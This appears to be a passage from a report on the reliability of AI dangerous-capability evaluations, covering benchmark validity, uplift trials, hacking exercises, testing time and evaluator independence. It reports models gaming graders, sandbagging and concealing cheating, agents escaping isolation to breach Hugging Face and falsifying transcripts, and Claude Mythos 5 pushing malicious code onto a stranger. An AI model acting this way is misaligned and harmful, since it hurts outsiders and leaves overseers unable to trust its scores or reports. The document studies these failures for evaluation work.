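Most of these papers (78%) defined what they wanted to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different researchers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their test items from whatever datasets were easily available, much as the X-ray researchers had done. Such items can have hidden limits. For example, a mathematics exam taken without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic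 easy, so a model's score on it may not predict how the model handles awkward numbers. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, defining the ability precisely, testing its components separately, choosing representative tasks and studying models' errors. The review's percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it may not describe developers' own dangerous-capability evaluations.

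Researchers can also look for evidence of validity by comparing scores across tests. Tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different abilities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks for supposedly different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same capability.

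One version of BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. It is often the only bias test developers report for a new commercial model, so a better score might mean that the model reasons better, not that it is less biased. However, a weak correlation between two safety tests does not prove that either is bad, because their makers may have had different but reasonable ideas of safety.

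Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to estimate the abilities behind the scores. The starting point is a model from psychology:

B = LF + E

Here B contains the scores of every AI model on every test, and F contains each model's unobserved abilities. L describes how strongly each test depends on each ability, and E covers errors and the peculiarities of individual tests. Kearns applied this to 4,395 language models and 19 groups of problems. In the simplest version, one ability accounted for 72% of the tests' shared variation, and it was partly a stand-in for model size. This is a serious problem for measuring a specific skill, because a larger model may do better on a test for reasons unrelated to that skill.

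Kearns then let abilities depend on model size and replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. The two largest abilities now accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. Using the curve without model size gave almost the same result, so the curve seems to be the main reason the abilities separated. When predicting scores on a group of problems it had not used, the new method was more accurate than an existing method in 12 of 19 cases, but the average improvement could easily be due to chance. The new method does not yet give evaluators a reliable way to certify a particular test.

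### When a model recognises the test

When a model recognises a test, its capability score can change as well as its conduct. GPT-5.2 added the unrequested setting for a grader it expected, writing in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." A programmer using the same model would have no hidden tests and might not want the extra feature. The score therefore partly reflects test-taking skill that is of no use outside tests.

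A test can also understate a model's capability if the model detects that it is in a dangerous-capability evaluation and deliberately underperforms. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This is a reason to doubt that its scores carry over unchanged to ordinary work, though it does not establish that they were too high or too low.

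### Checks, and what they miss

The most direct check for contamination is to see whether a model can reproduce the test. This can prove that the model has seen an item, but not that it hasn't, because the model may have learned from a reworded copy that it cannot recite. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that no single detection method covers every type of contamination, and that "none detected" applies only to the method used and the access the evaluators had.

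Evaluators can avoid much of this by writing new test items and keeping them private. OpenAI now recommends both private tests and a newer public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. But keeping items private doesn't fix a faulty grader. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench is not public and includes private tasks, yet it had the highest rate of successful cheating of the three benchmarks in CAISI's summary. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, as it did with Surgisphere's data.

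In dangerous-capability evaluations, weak elicitation and tests that reject correct solutions can leave a model's score below its true ability, even on a public test. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises treating the score as an upper bound on ability when only a public test is available, which is too simple for these evaluations.

Restricting internet access stops a system from looking up answers, but it may also make the system appear weaker than it would be in the hands of people who misuse it, since they will have the internet. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise in which CAISI now runs coding tests offline but lets models in cyber tests install software and visit a list of approved sites. CAISI also rewrote its instructions because some did not state that looking up a solution was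 forbidden.

Reading the transcripts can reveal cheating that the restrictions did not prevent. People can't read them all in full, so CAISI uses AI models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that each reviewer gets the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples. The reviewer then rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI averages the ratings of several reviewers. People checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

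This method still misses cases. Anthropic's first check missed three unintended solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 working as a single agent and nine by Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which an improved check found. Asking the model is not a reliable alternative, since AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Transcripts also do not reliably reveal contamination, because a memorised solution can look the same as one the model worked out.

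Altered copies of a task can expose memorisation. If a model solves the original but fails when the names and numbers change, it may have memorised the answer. It may also be sensitive to wording. Kearns cites studies in which trivial changes to a question shifted scores considerably. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) describes a stricter version, which changes the question so that a different option becomes correct. A model that ignores the question will give the same answer to both versions, so it can't get both right. But this only tests whether the model uses the part that changed, and a broken grader will accept a false solution to the copy just as it would to the original.

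Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered copies of coding tasks so that models could pass them only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases. This result shows how readily a model cheats when it has no other way to succeed, so evaluators cannot use it to correct the model's score on tasks it could have solved honestly.

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing. Like age in the London study, this agent sets a minimum that any useful result has to beat. The check would have revealed the fault in τ-bench before anyone published a score, but it cannot detect a shortcut that takes some skill to find.

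## Do test results predict what an AI system can do outside the test?

Removing leaks and shortcuts from a test makes the score a fair measure of how a system does on that test. It does not show whether the system could help an amateur in a laboratory or break into a company that is defending itself. External validation would show this, but for a virology test it would require records of many attempted biological attacks and of the AI system each attacker used.

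Evaluators have to use substitutes. In an uplift study, volunteers play the attackers and do safe tasks that resemble dangerous ones. In a realistic exercise, the AI system attacks real software or a detailed imitation of a network. Incidents, in which a system does something harmful that nobody asked for, have real outcomes, but they are hard to interpret because nobody designs them as experiments.

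### From virology questions to laboratory work

In early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A novice with such a model might still fail in the laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that the main barrier for an untrained person in biology is often skill, not knowledge. In their pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, employees with no laboratory experience attempted a procedure with either an AI model or only the internet.

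*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger trial, run by the research organisation Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and no training beyond safety and the use of AI. The assessors did not know which group each volunteer was in.

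The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a success-rate ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore found no evidence that AI helped novices finish the work, but the results are also consistent with AI doubling or halving their success rate.

The trial had only nine successes, so it had the same weakness as a COVID-19 validation study with few deaths. It would have needed at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

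Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, and a fivefold benefit is hard to reconcile with the data, at least for novices using those models.

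The question sets had not predicted how the models would fail. In one task, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely to request the right ones because the models often gave wrong technical details. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

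A second uplift study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, also compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, but on written and computer-based tasks instead of laboratory work. The researchers recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program. Their tests included the Virology Capabilities Test, which developers also give to models directly. This design can establish whether a novice can get a correct answer out of an AI system, but not whether the novice could then carry out the work, because the outcome is still a test score.

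Even a laboratory trial only approximates an attack. The volunteers had expensive equipment and eight free weeks, which many attackers would lack, but they could not ask an expert for help or keep trying for a year. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* states that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. Because a careful trial takes too long for a company's release schedule, it recommends new trials about every six months to validate the benchmarks. It also recommends trials with experts, who might gain more or less from AI than novices do.

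Estimating risk from a trial result requires further judgement. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. No data exist to check that figure. The original trial ended in August 2025, so it cannot rule out a larger effect from models released since.

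### Hacking exercises and saturated tests

Cyber evaluators can get closer to the real thing than biologists can, because an AI system can attack a copy of the same software that companies use. The security firm Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of exercises, without the safeguards in the released version. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the results were very different:

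| Exercises | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Atomic, medium and hard tasks | 22 of 22 |
| CyScenarioBench, long scenarios | 7 of 11 |
| FrontierCyber | 19 of 197 |

The system solved all 22 tasks in the first set, so the set is saturated. Failure on such a set supports an argument for safety, because a system that cannot perform the separate steps of an attack is unlikely to perform the whole attack. A perfect score doesn't prove that the system can carry out a whole attack, but the test can no longer help to rule it out. The test also cannot distinguish a system that only just solves all the tasks from a far stronger one, so it would not detect an improvement in the next model, even a large one.

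The biology question sets have reached a similar point. Once a model outscores nearly all the experts, its developer can no longer cite a lack of knowledge as a reason to expect no harm. The developer must either argue that the knowledge won't help people cause harm in practice, for which a trial is the best evidence, or assume that it might and add safeguards.

A harder test leaves room for improvement, but a low score on it is easy to misread. GPT-5.6 Sol solved under 10% of the FrontierCyber challenges and failed the other 178, but an attacker who can choose the target does not need a model that solves them all. Irregular also found that the model could discover and exploit serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, in several real systems of widely used kinds. The model still had clear limitations against well-defended targets.

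OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rated the model as High capability in cybersecurity but below Critical. In OpenAI's tests, the model could find flaws and build pieces of an attack, but it could not carry out a complete attack by itself against hardened targets. For example, it found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but did not turn them into a working attack "under the conditions tested". OpenAI added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

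### The attack on Hugging Face

That same week, OpenAI was running a difficult set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym on several models, with reduced safeguards. The AI agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got around both restrictions through a shared system for installing software, using it to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. On 11 July, they used two previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They later gained full control of one server and took some private data.

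Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which roughly 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI said it was sharing its first findings partly to help others "calibrate on what models are now capable of", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

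The attack does not establish that the system card was wrong two days after OpenAI published it. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part, reproducing one of the attacks and copying some private test data. Hugging Face's servers may also not have been hardened in the sense OpenAI meant in the card. The card's statement could therefore be accurate and still not prepare a reader for what happened.

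The incident is stronger evidence about the limits of scoring agents one at a time. The agents shared discoveries and divided the work, and Wijk and colleagues judged that this let them reach milestones they could not have reached alone. A score for agents working separately could not have measured what they could do together. The ExploitGym score did not reflect the attack either. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had got them. They kept attacking Hugging Face to learn more about the grader, and OpenAI found that this work did not improve their scores.

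Another reason failures on ExploitGym were a poor guide to ability is that some tasks were impossible to solve as specified. Many of the agents had a task like this, where the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. If all 198 were impossible, the highest honest score would be 78%. Some of the agents that failed these tasks also broke into a real company, so an evaluator who read the failures as weakness would have underestimated them.

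The attack shows that a group of such agents can break into at least one well-known company's systems, but it can't be used to estimate how often other groups would succeed elsewhere. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but they were not making separate attempts at the same target, and once one found a way in, others could follow. The records also have gaps, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated.

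### Failures caused by weak elicitation

Weak elicitation, or failing to draw out what a system can do, can also make test results falsely reassuring. A developer that had stopped after the first test of GPT-4 Turbo would have seen little cause for concern, but the system could do far more once other researchers gave it better software and tools.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test's result. A system that succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task will usually fail if tested once, but it has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts and a 92% chance in 50. If an attacker can easily check whether an attempt worked, as is often possible in hacking, the figure for 50 attempts is closer to what they could achieve. The figure for one or a few attempts is more relevant in a laboratory, where each attempt may take weeks.

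OpenAI reports that the agents behind most of the Hugging Face attack used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and that some tried riskier strategies as they used more. A quick evaluation with a tight limit on reasoning might have ended before they did so. But the incident does not measure the gap between quick and thorough elicitation, because the agents had help from one another and access to the internet as well as more reasoning time than in an ordinary test. To measure the gap, evaluators would have to run the same system on the same tasks and change only how much effort they put into elicitation.

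The user's skill can also limit a test result. Volunteers in the Active Site trial had four hours of training with AI, and Hong and colleagues found that the volunteers had difficulty getting accurate answers for some tasks. This makes the trial better evidence of what novices could do in 2025, but it is also a reason not to treat the result as an upper limit, because people get better at using AI and later tools may need less skill.

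Repeating a test does not make up for weak elicitation, where the set-up fails to bring out what the system can do. For example, 300 failures in 300 attempts would suggest a success rate below about 1%, but only with the tools and time the system had in the test.

### Can a test predict what a system will choose to do?

The attack on Hugging Face depended on both what the agents could do and what they chose to do, which need to be predicted separately. Another test that July led to the most detailed study of conduct so far. The UK's AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a defined target and deliberately left internet access on. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it used permissive conditions like these to find out what models can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions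 affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, the model had described the maintainer as simulated. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the episode with a simulated internet. They took the model's summary of its earlier work from just before it submitted the code, added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue.

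The attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 additions the model still attacked in every run. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Adding a section that told the model not to attack reduced attacks to 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

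The replay suggests that interviewing a model is an unreliable way to predict how it will behave, because a system can give the right answer about a situation and then act against that answer. The replay also weakens a common excuse for bad behaviour in tests, that the system knew the people involved weren't real. But the replay was itself a simulation, and the model may have noticed.

Järviniemi and colleagues next ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same general kind and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic had meanwhile built its own simulation after four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. It counted how often each model took a severely harmful action in the simulation. Three models appear in both studies.

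| Model | AISI's scenarios | Anthropic's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |

Both studies found a much higher rate of harm for Mythos 5 than for the two newer models, but the two studies' rates for the newer models differ by a factor of 30 or more. They used different scenarios and definitions of harm, so neither is necessarily wrong. In the terms used for COVID-19 models, the tests agree on ranking but disagree badly on calibration. A company could use either test to decide which of its models is more reckless, but neither gives a rate it could quote for ordinary use.

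A low attack rate in a test can also result from practical obstacles, and the rate could be higher where those obstacles are smaller. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in AISI's scenarios, but its written reasoning for holding back was mostly about practical obstacles. Mythos 5's reasoning was similar in its unsuccessful runs, in one of which it could not get past the check that keeps automated programs from opening accounts. The newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is more encouraging, but they also suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether these models held back for the reasons they gave or because they suspected a test.

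Anthropic's pre-release tests of its models' conduct gave no warning of behaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one, and expects that other gaps remain. Incidents reveal which situations the tests left out, but only if someone looks for them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents. It came across the fourth later, while collecting transcripts for outside investigators. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

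### Thirty failures in a row

A small test could easily have missed the 0.3% rate for Mythos 5.1. If the true rate is 0.3%, there is a 91% chance of seeing no attacks in 30 independent runs. In 1,000 runs, the expected number of attacks is about three, and the chance of seeing at least one is 95%.

The bound of about 3/*n* for a harm absent from *n* conversations has an exact form, which also applies to failed attempts. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

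p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system fails all 30 attempts at a task, the test cannot confidently rule out a success rate of 9.5%, because a system with that rate would fail all 30 attempts one time in 20. At that rate, people who made 1,000 independent attempts with the system would succeed 95 times on average.

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate could still be up to | Average successes in 1,000 later attempts, up to |
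|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The last two columns give upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. A developer with other good evidence that a system lacks an ability can reasonably expect a rate far below the limit. Without such evidence, "zero successes in 30 attempts" is a weak basis for releasing a system to millions of people, some of whom will try many times.

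How much the bound matters depends on the type of harm. Criminals can try the same trick on 1,000 companies in a day, so a 1% success rate would be useful to them. Attempting to make a biological weapon is slow and expensive, and each failure gives the authorities another chance to notice, so 1,000 attempts is unrealistic. But a single success could be far worse, so even a very low success rate matters.

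The calculation also assumes that later attempts resemble the ones in the test. Thirty failures at one task support a bound only for that task and set-up. Attempts must also be independent, which they aren't when agents share a message board. If 1,000 separate agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way into a system, at least one will probably find it. If that agent can tell the others, nearly all of them may get in.

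## How much time do evaluators get, and what happens to their findings?

The time evaluators have with a system partly determines how many attempts they can make at a task and how well they can prepare them. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had drastically cut this time. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) recounts that eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to assess new models. GPT-4, by contrast, had been tested for six months. At the time of the report, OpenAI was about to release o3, which outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

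The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays two further complaints. The first is that OpenAI had promised special tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but the newspaper found that it had run them only on older, weaker models. These tests involve training a model further on custom data to bring out what it can do. The second is that evaluators were testing checkpoints that OpenAI then continued to develop, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

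OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. It added that no standard required further training as part of a test. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Part of this reply is reasonable. A computer can run and mark many tests in a day, and a small update to a familiar model probably needs less scrutiny than GPT-4 did. Six months per model would also be hard to sustain. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists five reports on OpenAI models between January and November 2025, so tests of that length would have overlapped constantly. But automation does not address the complaint that the most thorough misuse tests had skipped the strongest models.

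### Testing periods and access on record

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that evaluators often got much less. Outside evaluators had one week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of the Code's figure, though a footnote in the paper gives "less than a week" for Sonnet 4.5.

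For other models, the type of access evaluators had is documented, but the number of days they had is harder to find. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints and final candidates of GPT-5. METR lists in detail what it received for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how much time it had.

| Model | Evaluators | Time | Access |
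|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI's testers | Six months | Not stated |
| o3 (April 2025) | OpenAI staff and outside groups | "Just days" | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Outside evaluators | One week | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and the UK's AISI | One week or less | Not stated |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Outside assessors | Not stated | Early checkpoints and final candidates |
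| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning |

The first two rows depend on the newspaper's account, and six entries are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that evaluators had a week or less at more than one company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a much longer test is now under way, with six people from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, working inside OpenAI for four months.

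Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal activity and train it further on their own data. With white-box access, they have full access to the model, including the signals used to adjust it during training.

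By this classification, METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had much more access than an ordinary user. Removing a model's safeguards keeps refusals from hiding an ability, and seeing its unedited reasoning helps evaluators tell whether it is unable or unwilling to do a task. But training the model further gives a more reliable upper limit on what it could do, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

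Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator could leak a method for getting around the safeguards, or carry one company's technical secrets to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of what each evaluator opened, and on-site document rooms.

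### What a short test leaves out

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators who get one to three weeks can often identify only obvious weaknesses. That is enough time to run existing question sets and try basic prompts, but usually not to design a new test, adapt an old one to the model or repeat a test that broke.

Short deadlines limit elicitation most, because much of it has to happen in sequence. Evaluators run the system, read what it did, work out why it failed, give it better tools and try again. If one round takes three business days, a week allows one round and 20 business days allow six. Adding computers does not help much, since people have to think between rounds. Better tools, like those that greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results, would come only in a later round.

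Repeated runs are easier to speed up. A rare success may appear only after many attempts, but if each attempt takes minutes, a well-funded team can run 100 at once, and OpenAI's point about automation holds. Agent tasks that take many hours are harder to speed up, particularly if the developer also limits how many requests an evaluator can send.

Evaluators also need time after the runs to check the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not reach a robust estimate of its time horizon. To get one, METR would have had to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. A rushed team that missed the cheating would have made the model look far more capable. As Charnock and colleagues point out, more time therefore reduces false alarms as well as false reassurance.

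Evaluators who wait for the final version of a model may have only days to test it. If they start earlier, they may be studying something different from what users get, because a model can change considerably in the last 20 business days before release. Developers can reduce this problem by giving evaluators both early and final versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, provided the evaluators have enough time at the end to repeat the most important tests.

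Even a long test would leave some questions open. METR worries that models may learn to hide misconduct from a company's monitoring. It writes that a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule this out, because checking requires deep access to internal systems. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, outside evaluators and governments may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control.

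### Who gains from a low score?

Unlike the academics who built COVID-19 models, an AI developer may gain from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, because a high score can require it to add safeguards or delay a release. In April 2025, OpenAI was competing with Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, and each extra week of testing gave a rival a chance to release first.

Developers may also want to publicize some dangerous capabilities. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, is dangerous but makes a model valuable to programmers. OpenAI itself rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. Evaluators may be biased toward alarming results, which attract more attention than dull ones. Still, the developer decides when testing starts and when the model is released, and an evaluator can do little about either.

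The developer also usually decides who may test an unreleased model. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists, 12 came from partnerships with the developer, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. METR accepts no payment for this work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that depends on such access has a reason not to anger the developer, and one that takes payment also risks losing a customer.

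A tester can have closer ties to a developer than METR does. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside AI models, is another of OpenAI's outside assessors. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests Goodfire values its independence.

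Contracts give developers more direct control. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Both sides informally understood that this review was for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warns that its work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". METR had worked under the same terms on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier.

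According to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators of OpenAI's models need approval to publish results from before a model's release, but not results from testing the released version afterward. The findings they can publish freely therefore come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

None of this proves that evaluators soften their findings, and METR provides a clear counterexample. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section, using some private material from the company, and publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim. This shows that an evaluator can receive private access and still criticise a company publicly, though one review cannot show how often evaluators hold back.

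Government evaluators depend less on a developer's goodwill, but they answer to politicians. The US testing centre CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

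### Do companies act on the findings?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, is an attempt to count. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then searched for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded. (Casper is also one of Charnock's co-authors, so the two papers are not entirely independent.)

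| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about leading AI models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific public response from the company | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 |

The 211 adverse findings had to come from tests rather than arguments and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. This is fair because it holds companies to standards they set themselves. The researchers fixed the criteria for significant risk in advance.

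Of the 179 significant findings, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response. The definition of a response is strict. The company must have taken a particular measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It must also have documented the measure publicly and explicitly credited it to the finding. A general promise to study the problem does not count. The hacking exercise that Anthropic added to its tests after the AISI incident probably would not count either, because a new test does not by itself make a model safer.

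A company can therefore act on a finding and still be among the 86%. It might fix a weakness without announcing it, since an announcement could tell attackers where to look in older models. It might correct the fault while training its next model and not mention the evaluator, or it might already have found the problem itself. The company also had less than four months to respond to a report published in August 2026 before the study came out. The study could not count findings that evaluators shared only privately with developers, who may have fixed some of those problems before release.

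If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179 would remain, or 43%. That is still a large share of significant risks, but nobody outside the companies can say whether half is the right guess. Even when a company responds publicly, its fix may not work.

The 86% measures how often the public can verify a response. It resembles the exclusion of more than 250 COVID-19 imaging papers for poor documentation, which left those models unproven but did not show that they were bad. But a hospital could decline to use an undocumented model, while people who might suffer from an AI-assisted attack have to rely on a company's repairs even when they are undocumented. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly complains that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

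Governments put little pressure on companies to respond to adverse findings. The Belfer researchers found public evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

### The pauses of 2026

The clearest public cases of a company slowing down followed incidents rather than outside evaluations. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company cited the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability.

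OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it monitors.

OpenAI determined on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical capabilities. Despite the pause, it was releasing the model within a month, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI said the pause was to secure its own systems, and its announcement did not give outside evaluators more time.

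A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to agents that had examined government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attributes it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

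During that pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any major reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's first pause. It argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Both companies had begun releasing some models to selected partners first, and neither had stopped development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than his company's policy. According to Kahn, he believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary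 slowdowns would become common until there were shared standards.

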